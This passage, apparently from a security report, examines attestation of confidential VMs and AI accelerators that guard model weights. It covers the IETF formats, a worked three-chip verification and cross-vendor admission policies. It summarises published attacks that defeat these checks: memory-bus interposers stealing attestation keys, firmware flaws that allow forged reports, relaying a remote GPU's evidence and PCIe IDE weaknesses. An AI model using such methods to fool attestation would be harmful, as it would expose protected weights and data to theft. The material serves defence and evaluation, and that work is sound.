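A program inside the VM, which the draft calls the lead attester, assembles the token. It passes the outside verifier's nonce to the processor and every device, collects their responses and signs the collection with its own key. The collection uses another format, the Conceptual Message Wrapper, which labels each item so that a verifier can interpret it. The IETF has published this wrapper as RFC 9999.

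The lead attester may also evaluate the devices itself and put only its conclusions in the token. The format is the same whether the token carries these results or raw evidence, and Poirier and colleagues concede that the receiver cannot always tell which it has. A field in the wrapper can mark the difference. A relying party that mistakes raw evidence for a result could accept a device that nobody has evaluated.

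Detailed evidence can also weaken privacy. A list of devices can reveal what kind of work a VM is doing, and stable device names can let someone follow the same job across restarts or between data centres. If there are several verifiers, the VM may need to encrypt each part of the evidence for the verifier that needs it.

The draft is still at an early stage. Smith (2026), in *Call for adoption*, asked the IETF's attestation working group in late August whether it supported taking the draft on, with replies due by 11 September. The group adopted it. The last individual version, number 11, is dated 25 September. The first working-group version of Poirier and colleagues' draft came out on 30 October, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* page in late November. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, but the contents can still change, and a chip maker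 that builds to version 10 may have to revise its software.

#### Reference values in one format

Even with a common evidence format, the verifier needs to know which measurements are good. The working group is therefore developing the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), a file in which a maker lists the expected measurements for its products. Each entry describes an environment, such as a particular maker's device model, and gives reference values or keys for it.

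The verifier is supposed to use the device names in a Device Assignment Token to find the right CoRIM entry. For an SPDM device, the name comes from the last certificate in its chain, for example "spdm:ACME:WIDGET:0123456789", where the final part is the serial number. The draft leaves the rules for turning such a name into a CoRIM lookup to a separate document.

Chip makers also need CoRIM profiles, because a GPU's measurements mean something different from a processor's. *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (Fossati, 2026) defines how to package the reference values and keys that a verifier needs for Arm's confidential VMs. The IETF also lists a similar draft for Intel's chips.

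CoRIM is further along than the device token. Version 12, from 1 November 2026, was in last call, when the group makes final comments before passing a document on for publication. The list also contains a working-group draft on attestation with several verifiers, and individual drafts on a combined result for Intel TDX with a confidential GPU and on an EAT profile for composite platforms. Several groups of engineers are evidently working on the same problem, and their formats could still diverge.

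None of these formats requires a maker to publish anything. If a GPU company releases reference values only in its own format, the owner also depends on whoever converts them. If it releases no reference values, the verifier can confirm who made the chip but cannot judge its firmware.

### One server with three components

In a hypothetical example, a server has an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, an NVIDIA GPU that uses bounce buffers, and an older network card without SPDM. The owner of the weights runs the verifier and sends the nonce a35f… to the confidential VM.

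The VM generated a key pair, K, when it started. It now asks the processor for a report that contains a hash of the nonce and K's public half. It also requests the GPU's measurements inside the SPDM session, using the same nonce. It then bundles everything and signs the bundle with K's private half. This signature replaces the hash of the GPU's report in the earlier formula, since it ties the GPU's evidence to the VM in the same way.

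```
Package, signed with the VM's key K
  Processor evidence: AMD SEV-SNP report
    VM measurement      7c10...
    report data         SHA-512(nonce ‖ public half of K)
  Device Assignment Token
    nonce               a35f...
    "spdm:CN=example-gpu,O=NVIDIA"
      measurements      64 records and the GPU's signature
      certificates      chain to NVIDIA's root
    "legacy-pcie:0000:01:02.0"
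      vendor ID         1234
      device ID         0042
```

The GPU's entry has no interface report, because a GPU that uses bounce buffers never goes through TDISP's locked state. The owner's verifier makes these checks:

1. **Processor.** The report's certificate chain ends at AMD's root, the signature is valid, the processor's firmware is recent enough and debugging is off.
2. **VM.** The measurement 7c10… belongs to an image that the owner has approved. The approval rests on two properties of that image: it accepts a GPU's report only through an SPDM session, and it never puts unencrypted data where other devices can reach it.
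3. **Package.** The verifier hashes the nonce it sent together with the public half of K and gets the value in the report data. K's signature on the package is valid. The device entries therefore came from this VM, in answer to this request.
4. **GPU.** The certificates lead to the verifier's own copy of NVIDIA's root, and NVIDIA has not revoked them. The GPU's signature covers the nonce a35f…, and all 64 records match NVIDIA's reference values.
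5. **Network card.** There is no signature to check. The card might be the model its numbers indicate, or the hypervisor might have made them up.

Requiring every component to pass suits the router in RFC 9334, but it would reject this server because of its network card. The network card never needs the unencrypted weights, so the owner can instead require that the parts inside the trust boundary pass and that everything else stay outside it.

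| Component | Result | What the owner allows |
|---|---|---|
| AMD processor and confidential VM | Pass | The VM receives the model's decryption key, encrypted to K |
| NVIDIA GPU | Pass | The VM may send the weights to the GPU |
| Older network card | No usable evidence | The card handles only ciphertext, through shared memory |

The verdict is to release the key. The processor's memory protection keeps the network card out of the VM's private memory regardless of what the VM's software does. But that software could still copy unencrypted data into shared memory, so the restriction in the table's last row also depends on the VM image whose measurement is 7c10….

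A relay fails at different points depending on where it happens. If the operator replaces the GPU's entry after the package leaves the VM, step 3 fails. If the operator puts a doctored card in the slot and forwards its messages to a genuine GPU elsewhere, the doctored card never gets the session keys. If the operator starts a VM whose software ignores the session, the VM's measurement is no longer 7c10…, so step 2 fails.

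Suppose instead that the VM leaves out the GPU's signature, as version 10 of the draft allows. The certificates are still genuine, but they are public and prove nothing about the accompanying measurements. The owner would have to trust that the approved image checked the signature before dropping it. That may be acceptable, but the VM is then verifying the GPU in place of the owner, so a verifier should report this case differently from one where the signature is included.

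A single "pass" for all three components would also hide the network card's result. An owner who needs that result should ask for a separate one for each component, so that later rules can treat them differently.

### Two roots for the same component

Adding verifiers does not necessarily make an approval more reliable. Suppose that an attacker has a 1 percent chance of corrupting any one verifier, and that the chances are independent. If one verifier judges the processor and another judges the GPU, a bad chip gets through when either is corrupt:

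1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent

If two verifiers judge the same chip and both must approve it, the attacker has to corrupt both:

0.01² = 0.01 percent

The numbers are only illustrative, and real failures are seldom independent, since two verifiers that use the same library or reference values can make the same mistake. But the calculation shows that a customer who wants protection against a corrupt vendor needs more than one vendor to approve each important part of a mixed server.

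The recommended way to release keys in C8s follows this principle. The customer runs a separate service that holds the model's decryption key. After the Certificate Distribution Service approves a program, the customer's service checks the attestation again, against the hardware vendor's root, and encrypts the key to the program's public key. The cluster's service forwards the encrypted key but cannot read it. An attacker who takes over the cluster's service could issue false certificates but could not obtain the model key. A customer whose key system can't do this may use a fallback in which the unencrypted key briefly passes through the cluster's service. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker controlling the service at that moment could read the key.

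This arrangement uses two verifiers but one hardware root, so it would not help if someone stole the processor maker's signing keys. Apple has gone further in a commercial service, Private Cloud Compute, which runs Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The service originally ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple announced in June 2026 that some of this work would move to Google Cloud, on servers with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chips.

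*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google's account of the same system, describes what each chip does. Intel TDX isolates the virtual machines, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs protect the data during the heavy computation, and Titan helps secure the boot process and the hardware platform. The three roots of trust belong to three companies, and one of them, Google, also operates the data centre.

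Apple uses "at least two separate roots of trust from independent vendors" to attest the software of components that an attacker could use to leak users' data. If a component's two roots are Intel's and Google's, for example, a thief with Intel's keys could not pass off altered software without also defeating Titan. Apple has not listed which components get this treatment or which roots cover each one. The claim covers only software, so it does not show that two vendors have vouched for the circuits in each chip.

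To deal with tampering in the supply chain, Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. Entries can be added but not removed, and anyone with the ledger can check this cryptographically. The ledger makes a relay harder, because a verifier can reject a GPU that is not listed. It would expose a relay between two listed servers only if it also recorded which GPU belongs with which processor, and Apple does not specify in its announcement whether it does.

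Confidential computing normally tries to leave the host's operating system out of the trusted computing base, but Apple includes everything from the firmware through the host and guest operating systems to the application. Apple verifies all of these because it does not want to rely on the confidential VM alone to stop an attacker with privileged access to the host, such as one using a side channel. More software therefore has to be correct, but a flaw in the VM's isolation does not immediately expose the data. Google and Apple wrote an open-source version of the host software so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple also keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential VM that receives no outside input.

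Apple, not Google, decides which software is acceptable, because Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved. In Google's Private AI Compute, as NCC Group reviewed it in 2025, Google filled that role itself. Apple's users still depend on Apple and the chip makers, but an operator at Google cannot approve a modified server. Apple said the protections were being phased in during a summer preview, and it promised researchers access to the binaries and live machines, with a fuller technical guide later in 2026. The announcement is Apple's own description of its design.

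A company that makes neither the chips nor the servers can also serve as a second root of trust. Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* reported in June 2026 that DigiCert, best known for issuing website certificates, would independently attest workloads and computing environments on Google Cloud. The service is meant to complement Google's own attestation, and its expected customers include regulated industries.

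How much DigiCert's attestation adds depends on what DigiCert checks before it signs. If it receives the processor's evidence and compares it with independently obtained reference values, a customer has a second verifier, and Google would need DigiCert's cooperation to misreport a server. But if DigiCert signs results that Google has already produced, the customer gets a familiar certificate and little new protection. The announcement doesn't make clear which of these DigiCert does, and it doesn't mention GPUs. A customer with a model to protect would need to ask whether DigiCert's attestation covers the accelerator's evidence, and whether anything ties that evidence to the confidential VM.

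## How can a machine that passed its checks still be compromised?

All five checks on the example server could succeed while somebody copies the weights. A verifier's "pass" depends on assumptions that no signature can confirm: the signing key has never left its chip, the link works as specified, the approved firmware has no exploitable flaw, and nothing important has changed since the chips signed. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found cases where each of these assumptions failed.

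### Keys that leave their chip

The processor encrypts a confidential VM's data before sending it to the memory modules. On current servers this encryption is deterministic, so the same value written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the wires between processor and memory can't decrypt the traffic directly, but can see when a value recurs at the same address. If the processor is computing a signature at the time, these repetitions can reveal the signing key.

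Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *TEE.fail* on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory. They used an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module. Theirs cost under $1,000 in second-hand parts, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. They attacked an Intel server in "UpToDate" status, meaning that Intel considered it fully patched, and extracted the key that certifies its attestation keys. They could then sign a report for any VM, including an unprotected one.

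The result on AMD's Zen 5 processors was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM, but do not claim to have obtained AMD's own attestation key. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog with a timeline of such attacks, seems to overstate the AMD result by listing attestation keys from both makers among the results.

Chuang and colleagues presented the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own, and ran a notebook server and a chatbot front end outside any TEE. They did this without attacking a GPU or learning NVIDIA's keys.

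In the server example, the thief forges a processor report that contains the approved measurement 7c10… and a hash of the owner's nonce and the thief's public key. The thief then fetches a fresh report from a genuine GPU elsewhere. Every signature is valid, so the owner encrypts the model's key with the thief's public key. An SPDM session would normally stop this relay, but a thief who can forge the processor's report doesn't have to run the software that requires one.

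A stolen key also works away from the server it came from, so an attacker who steals one from a poorly guarded Intel processor can fool a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel processor. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only listed processors in known, secure locations, and several blockchain projects have begun to do so. A company that makes the chip, holds its keys and runs the verifier, as Google does for its TPUs, could produce a false result without stealing a key.

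Other groups attacked the same wires. Two attacks from earlier in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, targeted older DDR4 servers with Intel's 3rd-generation Xeons. WireTap only read the traffic, while Battering RAM redirected memory addresses to read and write protected data, according to Intel. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed in *DDRop* a small board that makes selected DDR5 writes disappear. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly because these memory encryption schemes do not check that data is current. On Intel TDX, they switched a confidential VM into debug mode and forged attestation reports. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the board costs under $200, that the effect on AMD is more limited, and that software alone offers no simple fix.

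Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope because they require physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, which covers 4th- and 5th-generation Xeons and Xeon 6, does not change the company's earlier position. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot update the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no planned mitigation. Both companies responded to DDRop in the same way.

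This position matches what the two companies had already published. It is tolerable for a customer who trusts the provider's buildings and staff, but much less so for a network that lets anyone join with a server at home. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers also named plausible attackers inside ordinary data centres, including rogue employees, technicians and the police, as well as anyone who could tamper with memory modules in the factory or in transit. For a customer who fears any of these people, a valid processor report is not sufficient.

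### A flaw in the link's specification

The second assumption failed because a standard itself had flaws. *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (CERT Coordination Center, December 2025) described three weaknesses in IDE, all found by Intel employees (The Hacker News, 2025). A chip could follow the specification and still have them.

| Identifier | What goes wrong | Possible effect |
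|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612 | A receiving port lacks a check that would catch reordered packets | The receiver uses stale data |
| CVE-2025-9613 | A request times out, and a later request reuses the number that matches it to its reply | A reply reaches the wrong request, perhaps one from a different VM |
| CVE-2025-9614 | A device moves to another VM without a full clearing or re-keying of its stream | Old writes from the first VM take effect in the second |

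Intel and AMD confirmed that all three flaws affect their products. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) lists the EPYC 9005 series as possibly affected, and *SC Media's New PCIe flaws hit Intel, AMD processors* names certain Xeon 6 models. NVIDIA reported that it was not affected. CERT listed 25 organisations on 9 December and gave 19 of them, including Google, Arm, Microsoft and Amazon, the status "unknown".

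AMD scored each flaw 1.8 out of 10 for severity, partly because an attacker needs local access and high privileges. Those conditions are reassuring on an ordinary server, but confidential computing assumes a hostile operator who has both, so the score fits this setting poorly. However, the attacks are also complex, and AMD rates their direct effects as low.

Few customers depend on IDE so far, because NVIDIA's GPUs were still using bounce buffers in mid-2026. The flaws matter more for direct access, which Intel offers on Xeon 6. Google chose EPYC 9005 processors for TPU 8tx, so it will need the corrected firmware if that system uses IDE.

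PCI-SIG, which maintains PCIe, issued an erratum for version 6.0 and a draft change to version 7.0. The change will be in versions 6.5 and 7.1, and makers can also apply it to 5.x systems. Customers receive the fixes as firmware updates. CERT warns that operating systems and applications may not detect the errors, because IDE works below them. A model's owner therefore cannot test the link from inside the VM and has to infer from the firmware versions in the reports whether each end has the fix.

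### Signed firmware that is flawed

*Tom's Hardware*'s "Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'" describes an attack on a genuine AMD platform. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that a malicious operator could interfere with how the processor routes memory traffic during start-up. The security processor then failed to set up the table that records which VM owns each page of memory, but reported success. This let the hypervisor read and alter a confidential VM's memory and forge its attestation reports. The attack needs no physical access and worked every time on Zen 5. AMD learned of it in August 2025 and published guidance in April 2026, with patches for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5.

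Five months later, XCA's *Mior* (2026), from the project behind Fabricked, described a related attack in which an operator can redirect the security processor's memory traffic to a device the operator controls. The start-up checks pass, but the memory protections again stay uninitialised.

Accelerators have also been compromised. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses memory so intensively that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *GPUBreach (2026)* used this technique to alter a GPU's page tables and take control of the GPU, then exploited a flaw in NVIDIA's driver to gain higher privileges on the host. The full attack worked on the one GPU where the researchers produced real bit flips. GPUThor, a later attack from the University of Toronto, defeated the error correction that NVIDIA had recommended as a defence. According to *TechRadar's Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, it gave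 an unprivileged GPU program administrator control of the host on four workstation cards, and no patch existed at the time.

The result on those four cards shows that a compromised accelerator can reach the host through its driver, a route that a bounce buffer leaves open. It doesn't show that a confidential GPU would be compromised in the same way, because the cards belong to the Ampere generation, which predates NVIDIA's confidential mode, and the H100 and B200 use a different type of memory. The exposed metadata that Gu and colleagues found on the H100 is a milder problem that is also present with approved firmware.

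#### From the fix to the refusal

A fix protects an owner only after the owner's verifier raises its minimum security version. Until then, a hostile operator can keep running the old release or roll back to it. AMD makes it harder to lie about the version by deriving the report-signing key partly from the firmware's version numbers, so old firmware lacks the key for a newer version.

Owners may not know that they should raise the minimum firmware version they accept. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD released the first fix on 10 November 2025 and published the advisory nine months later, on 11 August 2026. The delay gave operators time to update before attackers heard of the flaw, but it left owners without a public explanation of why the old version was dangerous.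 AMD also treats this attack as outside its threat model, though in this case it chose to supply fixes.

According to the same advisory, one update for the EPYC 7003 series did not change the boot loader's version, so a verifier that checks only that number cannot tell patched machines from unpatched ones. AMD marks the patched machines with a separate bit in the platform information, which the verifier also has to check.

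Raising the minimum version early reduces the number of servers an owner can use. Suppose a provider needs 90 days to update 90 servers, one a day. An owner who refuses the old version from day 30 can use only 30 servers at first. An owner who waits until day 90 can use all of them throughout, but accepts vulnerable ones for three months. The tradeoff depends on how fast the provider updates, and for some owners it makes sense to move the most valuable model to patched servers first.

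If someone steals a chip's keys, its certificate has to be revoked, because the thief's reports can claim the newest firmware. Revoking the certificate blocks only that chip. It is hard to find out which chip to revoke, because the thief owns the server and will not report the theft, and the forged reports look normal. NVIDIA can also revoke a manifest's certificate, which blocks one release on every GPU. A firmware flaw that lets attackers load unsigned code is harder to classify. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes one from February 2025, when Google found that AMD's processors checked microcode signatures with an insecure hash, so the flaw was in the check meant to keep out bad code.

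### After the report

Attestation shows a machine's state at the time of the check, and that state can change before the job runs. In Fabricked, the operator could switch on debug mode after the VM had passed attestation, and the guest would not detect the change.

The simplest remedy is to attest again, as C8s requires at each certificate renewal. If a VM must renew every 24 hours and a compromise happens at a random time, the attacker keeps access for 12 hours on average and 24 at most, provided the new evidence reveals the compromise. It would reveal a reset into other firmware or a release the owner has since rejected, but not a takeover of running firmware like the one in the release 7 example.

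Detection can come too late to protect a model's weights, because 100 GB can leave a B200 in about ten seconds at the faster rate that Asad and Grunseid measured. Repeated attestation is more useful for protecting prompts, because the owner can still withhold new ones if a check fails.

Two designs from 2026 watch the work itself.

#### Following the program's path

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026, five of them at NVIDIA) uses control-flow attestation, which records the path a program takes through its own code. Before the job runs, a trusted system builds a graph of every permitted step from one block of code to the next. The device then sends a trace of the steps it took, and a verifier rejects any step that is not in the graph.

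A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so tracing each one would be unmanageable. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose members normally execute the same instruction. WarpGuard therefore has one thread log for the whole warp, which cuts the trace by up to a factor of 32. When a warp splits at a branch, one thread in each part logs.

The design also links the host's execution to the GPU's through a policy that lists the permitted GPU programs and launch settings for each place in the host program that launches GPU work. Lindenmeier and colleagues give the example of an attacker who swaps a robot's obstacle detector for another approved model that usually finds no obstacle. Both programs are genuine and each follows its own graph, so only checking the policy for that launch point reveals the swap.

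They tested a prototype on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. It caught a memory-overflow attack that made a GPU program jump into a function it should never have called. The cost was high:

| Workload | Slowdown when logging every block | Slowdown when logging only functions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight AI models | 15.5 to 120 times | 1.9 to 6.9 times |
| SPECaccel, a general GPU benchmark | 2.4 to 128 times (mean 39.3) | 1.2 to 113 times (mean 26.7) |

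Lindenmeier and colleagues call the overhead moderate and attribute most of it to the general-purpose tools that insert the logging code. Even in the best AI result, throughput falls by about half, compared with 1 to 14 percent for confidential mode on Blackwell inference servers. Hardware for recording such traces would probably reduce the overhead more than better tools would, but GPUs have no public hardware that does this.

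The WarpGuard prototype is also incomplete. It collects the processor's trace without verifying it, and a person has to compare the launches with the policy. The GPU's log sits in memory that a hijacked GPU program could overwrite before the host reads it. WarpGuard fingerprints GPU programs with FNV-1a, a 64-bit hash that resists accidental collisions but not deliberate ones. The fingerprint covers only the position and operation code of each instruction. If the operation code leaves out constants, as it usually does, an attacker might change a number in the program without changing the fingerprint. WarpGuard also trusts the operating system, the driver and NVIDIA's CUDA software. It checks for hijacked applications and would not detect hijacked firmware.

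#### Approving the whole job

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) checks each job before it starts. It uses an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a designer can configure after manufacture, with an ordinary processor on the same silicon. The processor starts the accelerator by writing the addresses and sizes of the data to a list of registers. Ordinarily the accelerator accepts each write as it arrives, so compromised software can change an address or resend an old job.

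In WADJET, a separate board approves each job by encrypting and authenticating its full list of 12 register writes (96 bytes) together with a sequence number. The processor can reach the accelerator's registers only through a gate in the FPGA's circuits. The gate decrypts the job into a holding area, checks the authentication tag, and checks that the sequence number is higher than any it has accepted. It records the number as used before writing the registers itself, with the start command last, so a job that fails partway cannot run again.

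Some earlier designs check each write separately, which lets software join the first part of one approved job to the rest of another. El-Hadedy modelled this attack, and the model accelerator started an unapproved combination in 8,000 of 11,000 attempts with separate checks and in none with the whole-job check. In tests on a Zynq-7020 chip running a small language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of 14,700 altered or repeated ones. A formal proof on the gate's source code covers untested inputs, but it assumes that the cipher circuit works correctly.

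The gate raises the time to start a job from about 3 to 13 microseconds, or 0.5 to 1.4 percent of the accelerator's running time on these jobs. This excludes the time the separate board needs to approve and deliver each job. The delay could take up a larger share of the running time on a fast GPU. Asad and Grunseid's simulated step of text generation made about 181 launches in 2.6 milliseconds, and an extra 10 microseconds per launch would add 1.8 milliseconds unless the program grouped its launches into larger jobs.

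WADJET moves trust to the approving board and to whoever loads the gate's key. Untrusted software must also be unable to reset or reconfigure the FPGA, since a reset erases the record of used jobs. The gate does not protect the data in memory, so an attacker could replace an approved job's inputs without changing the job itself. For an owner worried about theft, the gate's main value is that it would stop hijacked software from pointing the accelerator at addresses the approving board did not choose.

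Some leaks would escape both designs because every chip behaves as intended. Researchers claimed that a malicious host can infer a confidential VM's data from its memory access patterns. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responds that software inside the VM should follow its guidance on avoiding such patterns. The owner would have to check whether the approved image follows that guidance.

### If one component falls

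The next table applies these failures to one confidential VM, one accelerator and the PCIe link between them.

| What fails | What an attacker can read | What an attacker can alter | Does the combined verdict still say "pass"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor's attestation key | Everything the owner releases to the false VM | Everything the false VM computes or reports | Yes, until the verifier rejects that chip |
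| Processor's memory protection | All the VM's memory, including its session keys for the accelerator | The VM's data and software, and the jobs it submits | Yes, until the verifier refuses the flawed firmware |
| Accelerator's key or running firmware, with a bounce buffer | The weights and prompts that the VM sends it | The results it returns | Yes, until revocation or a higher minimum version |
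| Accelerator's key or running firmware, with direct access | The same, and the VM's private memory | The same, and the VM's private memory | Yes, until revocation or a higher minimum version |
| IDE on the link, through the 2025 flaws | Possibly data delivered to the wrong VM | Which data a chip receives, through stale or misdirected packets | Yes, until the verifier requires corrected firmware |

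The verdict shows "pass" in every row, so the owner cannot use it to identify the compromised component. The damage depends on which component it is. A compromised processor exposes everything, because the VM holds the weights and the keys to the accelerator, while a compromised accelerator exposes whatever it can access. Adding a chip therefore increases the risk to a secret only if the new chip can access that secret or take over something that can.

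Suppose a 400 GB model runs on eight accelerators that hold 50 GB each, while the VM keeps a full copy in private memory. Suppose also that each of the nine chips has an independent 1 percent chance of compromise. With direct access, any of them can expose the whole model:

1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 8.6 percent

With bounce buffers, the whole model leaks if the processor is compromised, which has a 1 percent chance, or if all eight accelerators are compromised, which has a negligible chance. The chance of losing at least 50 GB is still 8.6 percent, so bounce buffers limit the size of a loss without making one less likely.

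Eight identical accelerators may not fail independently, because they run the same firmware and one flaw may compromise all of them, exposing the whole model even with bounce buffers. If four of the eight came from another maker, a flaw in one maker's firmware would expose only half the model, but a flaw could come from either maker. If the processor and each maker's firmware have a 1 percent chance apiece of being compromised, using two makers instead of one raises the chance of exposing at least half the model from about 2 to about 3 percent and lowers the chance of exposing all of it from about 2 to about 1 percent.

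Containment also requires the VM's driver to treat every message from an accelerator as potentially hostile, because a flaw like the one in *GPUBreach* could let an attacker who controls the accelerator take over the VM. Containment fails if the accelerators share one group secret for their links. Refusing to admit a device may not be enough either, because in Mior the device that stood in for memory corrupted the processor's start-up before any VM could reject it.

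## Can the same rules be enforced on every vendor's chips?

Attestation only reports a chip's condition, so a rule such as "no debugging" is enforced only if some component refuses to continue when the report is bad. An owner who uses accelerators from several makers has to check whether reports in different formats satisfy the same rule, and make sure the refusal happens where the operator cannot override it.

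### Where the refusal happens

A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to servers, can withhold a job from any server whose accelerator fails its checks. This suits a company that runs its own data centre and wants to keep jobs off accelerators with outdated firmware. In a rented data centre, the operator runs the scheduler, so a dishonest operator can ignore a failed check.

A key service can withhold the key that decrypts a model's weights, and this works the same way for every vendor's accelerators because the refusal happens outside the chip. If the owner of the weights runs the service, the operator can't override a refusal. But the service can't take a key back once the job starts. It also can't stop jobs that don't need its key, such as a company training a new model on its own data and chips.

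The accelerator's firmware can also block operations that break a rule. Secure boot does this, and so does a TDISP device that rejects memory requests after someone changes its locked settings. Firmware can enforce a rule throughout a job, even against the chip's owner, but only the chip's maker can write and sign that firmware, so a rule that relies on it covers a mixed set of chips only if every maker builds the rule in.

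In the example job, the key service refuses a bad host and the VM refuses a bad accelerator.

### One policy on three chips

Suppose the owner's admission policy has five rules:

1. The accelerator runs firmware that the owner has approved.
2. Its security version number is at or above a minimum.
3. Nobody has debugged it since its last reset.
4. The link to the host is encrypted.
5. It runs only programs on the owner's list.

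The owner wants to apply this policy to three hypothetical accelerators from different makers. Chip A is the accelerator from the earlier SPDM example, which uses DMTF's standard measurement types. Chip B uses the measurement layout of a real network adapter, which NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* documents block by block. Chip C sends a signed token that follows the *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*, a common evidence format for devices from different makers. The profile comes from the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware.

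| Rule | Chip A | Chip B | Chip C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved firmware | Block 1, one hash | Blocks 2 and 11, two hashes | Hash in the measurements claim |
| Minimum security version | Block 2, an 8-byte number | Blocks 9 and 10, numbers of 3 bytes and 1 byte | Version field, recommended but not required |
| No debugging since reset | Block 254, device mode | Block 14, status of debug tokens | Mandatory debug-status claim |
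| Link encrypted | Not in the measurements; TDISP interface report if the chip supports TDISP | No evidence | Hardware setting in the maker's own format |
| Approved programs only | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

All three chips report firmware hashes, but each maker decides what a hash covers. A maker can describe its blocks in a manifest, which DMTF allows in two forms. The maker defines all of the free-form version. The structured version starts with a standard header that identifies who defined the rest, so software can at least tell whose documentation it needs. Block numbering can differ even between one company's products. In NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements*, block 3 holds the hash of the network firmware, but on the ConnectX-8 it holds the hash of a server builder's configuration.

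Each product counts its security versions separately, so the numbers can't be compared across products. Suppose chip A reports 7, chip B reports 12 and 3 for its two firmware images, and chip C reports 45. Chip C's higher number does not mean its firmware is newer than chip A's, and a common minimum of 6 would reject chip B even if both its images were the latest. The owner therefore needs a separate minimum for each number.

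A verifier can also misread the numbers. DMTF recommends an 8-byte integer for this field but lets the maker choose the byte order. Chip B stores its numbers with the least significant byte first, so 12 appears as the bytes 0c 00 00. A verifier that assumes the opposite order would read 12 as 786,432 and version 5 as 327,680, so an outdated release would pass any sensible minimum.

The rule against debugging depends on definitions that can differ widely. DMTF's device-mode block has separate fields for invasive and non-invasive debugging, showing whether each is active now and whether it has been active since the last reset. Chip C's debug status takes one of five values defined in RFC 9711, and a value of 2 or higher means that debugging has been off at least since the last start-up. The DICE certificates described earlier can carry a single debug flag, which cannot show whether debugging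 has been active since the last reset. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft for public review, notes that what is accessible when the flag is set depends on the environment.

Chip B uses block 14 to report debug tokens, which are signed permissions to use debugging features. Each kind of token has one bit for "used since the last reset" and another for "in use now", so the block's expected value is zero. But NVIDIA lists three layouts for the ConnectX-8. In another layout, block 14 is reserved and the expected value has every bit set, and in the third it holds a firmware hash. Block 1 seems to give the layout version, so a verifier has to read it before interpreting anything else.

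SPDM has no measurement type for the state of the link. NVIDIA (2025) lists SPDM 1.1 and eight supported commands for its network devices, and none of them opens an encrypted session. A chip with only those commands has no SPDM session through which the host could deliver IDE keys. An owner who requires IDE would therefore reject such a chip, and would also reject an H100, which uses a bounce buffer instead. A better rule is that no unencrypted data crosses the link. The owner can check this through the TDISP interface report for a chip with direct access, or through the measurement of the VM image for a chip that uses a bounce buffer.

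No common field covers the last rule, because accelerators normally receive their programs after attestation. The Ascend-CC prototype is an exception, since it attests each task on the accelerator. For other chips, the evidence has to come from the host. In *EnclaveX*, for example, a module in the VM's kernel hashes the AI program before the key service releases anything. The rule is therefore fairly easy to apply across makers, because the same host software can check the program for any accelerator.

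### Hash lists, shared claims and adapters

The owner can write the policy as a list of approved hashes. Vendors then don't need to agree on what their measurements mean, because the check only compares hashes. But the owner has to update the list with every release, and can't use it to write a rule such as "any version since the fix". Suppose an accelerator has five parts with separate firmware, and the owner accepts three releases of each. The list has 15 entries if the chip reports each part separately, but may need 3⁵ = 243 if it reports a single running hash of all five.

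With shared claims, every chip reports the same labelled values, and the owner's rules still work after firmware updates. The Open Compute Project (OCP) profile requires only four claims, which the project's rules treat as enough to judge a device: a nonce, the debug status, the profile's identifier and the measurements. The measurements "should" include the security version number, but a chip that omits it can still conform. The profile also allows up to five private claims for each maker's own purposes. Its only signature algorithm is ECDSA P-384, so a chip that signs with ML-DSA will need a new profile.

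Shared claims also rely on each maker to label its chips honestly. A maker might report debugging as disabled because customers can't use it, even though its own engineers still can.

An adapter is verifier code that translates one maker's reports into a common form. Adapters are the only option for many chips already in service, but each one is trusted code that somebody has to write from the maker's documentation. According to the Trusted Computing Group draft, some makers had used a certificate identifier for their own formats before the group gave it a standard meaning. The group makes those companies responsible for telling verifiers how to recognise the exceptions, for example by checking the company name in the certificate. Common reference-value formats also have vendor variations, such as the extensions in the IETF's *Intel profile* (2024), an expired draft.

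An owner with mixed hardware will probably need all three methods. Adapters can translate the reports into shared claims, most of the rules can use those claims, and a hash list can cover the few releases that somebody has reviewed closely. An adapter that doesn't recognise a report's layout should mark the value as missing, because guessing could admit a bad chip.

### Weaker rules or fewer chips

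Suppose 80 of a provider's 100 servers have accelerators that can show whether anyone has debugged them since the last reset. The other 20 can show only whether debugging is on now. The owner can keep requiring no debugging since the last reset and use 80 servers, or require only that debugging is off now and use all 100.

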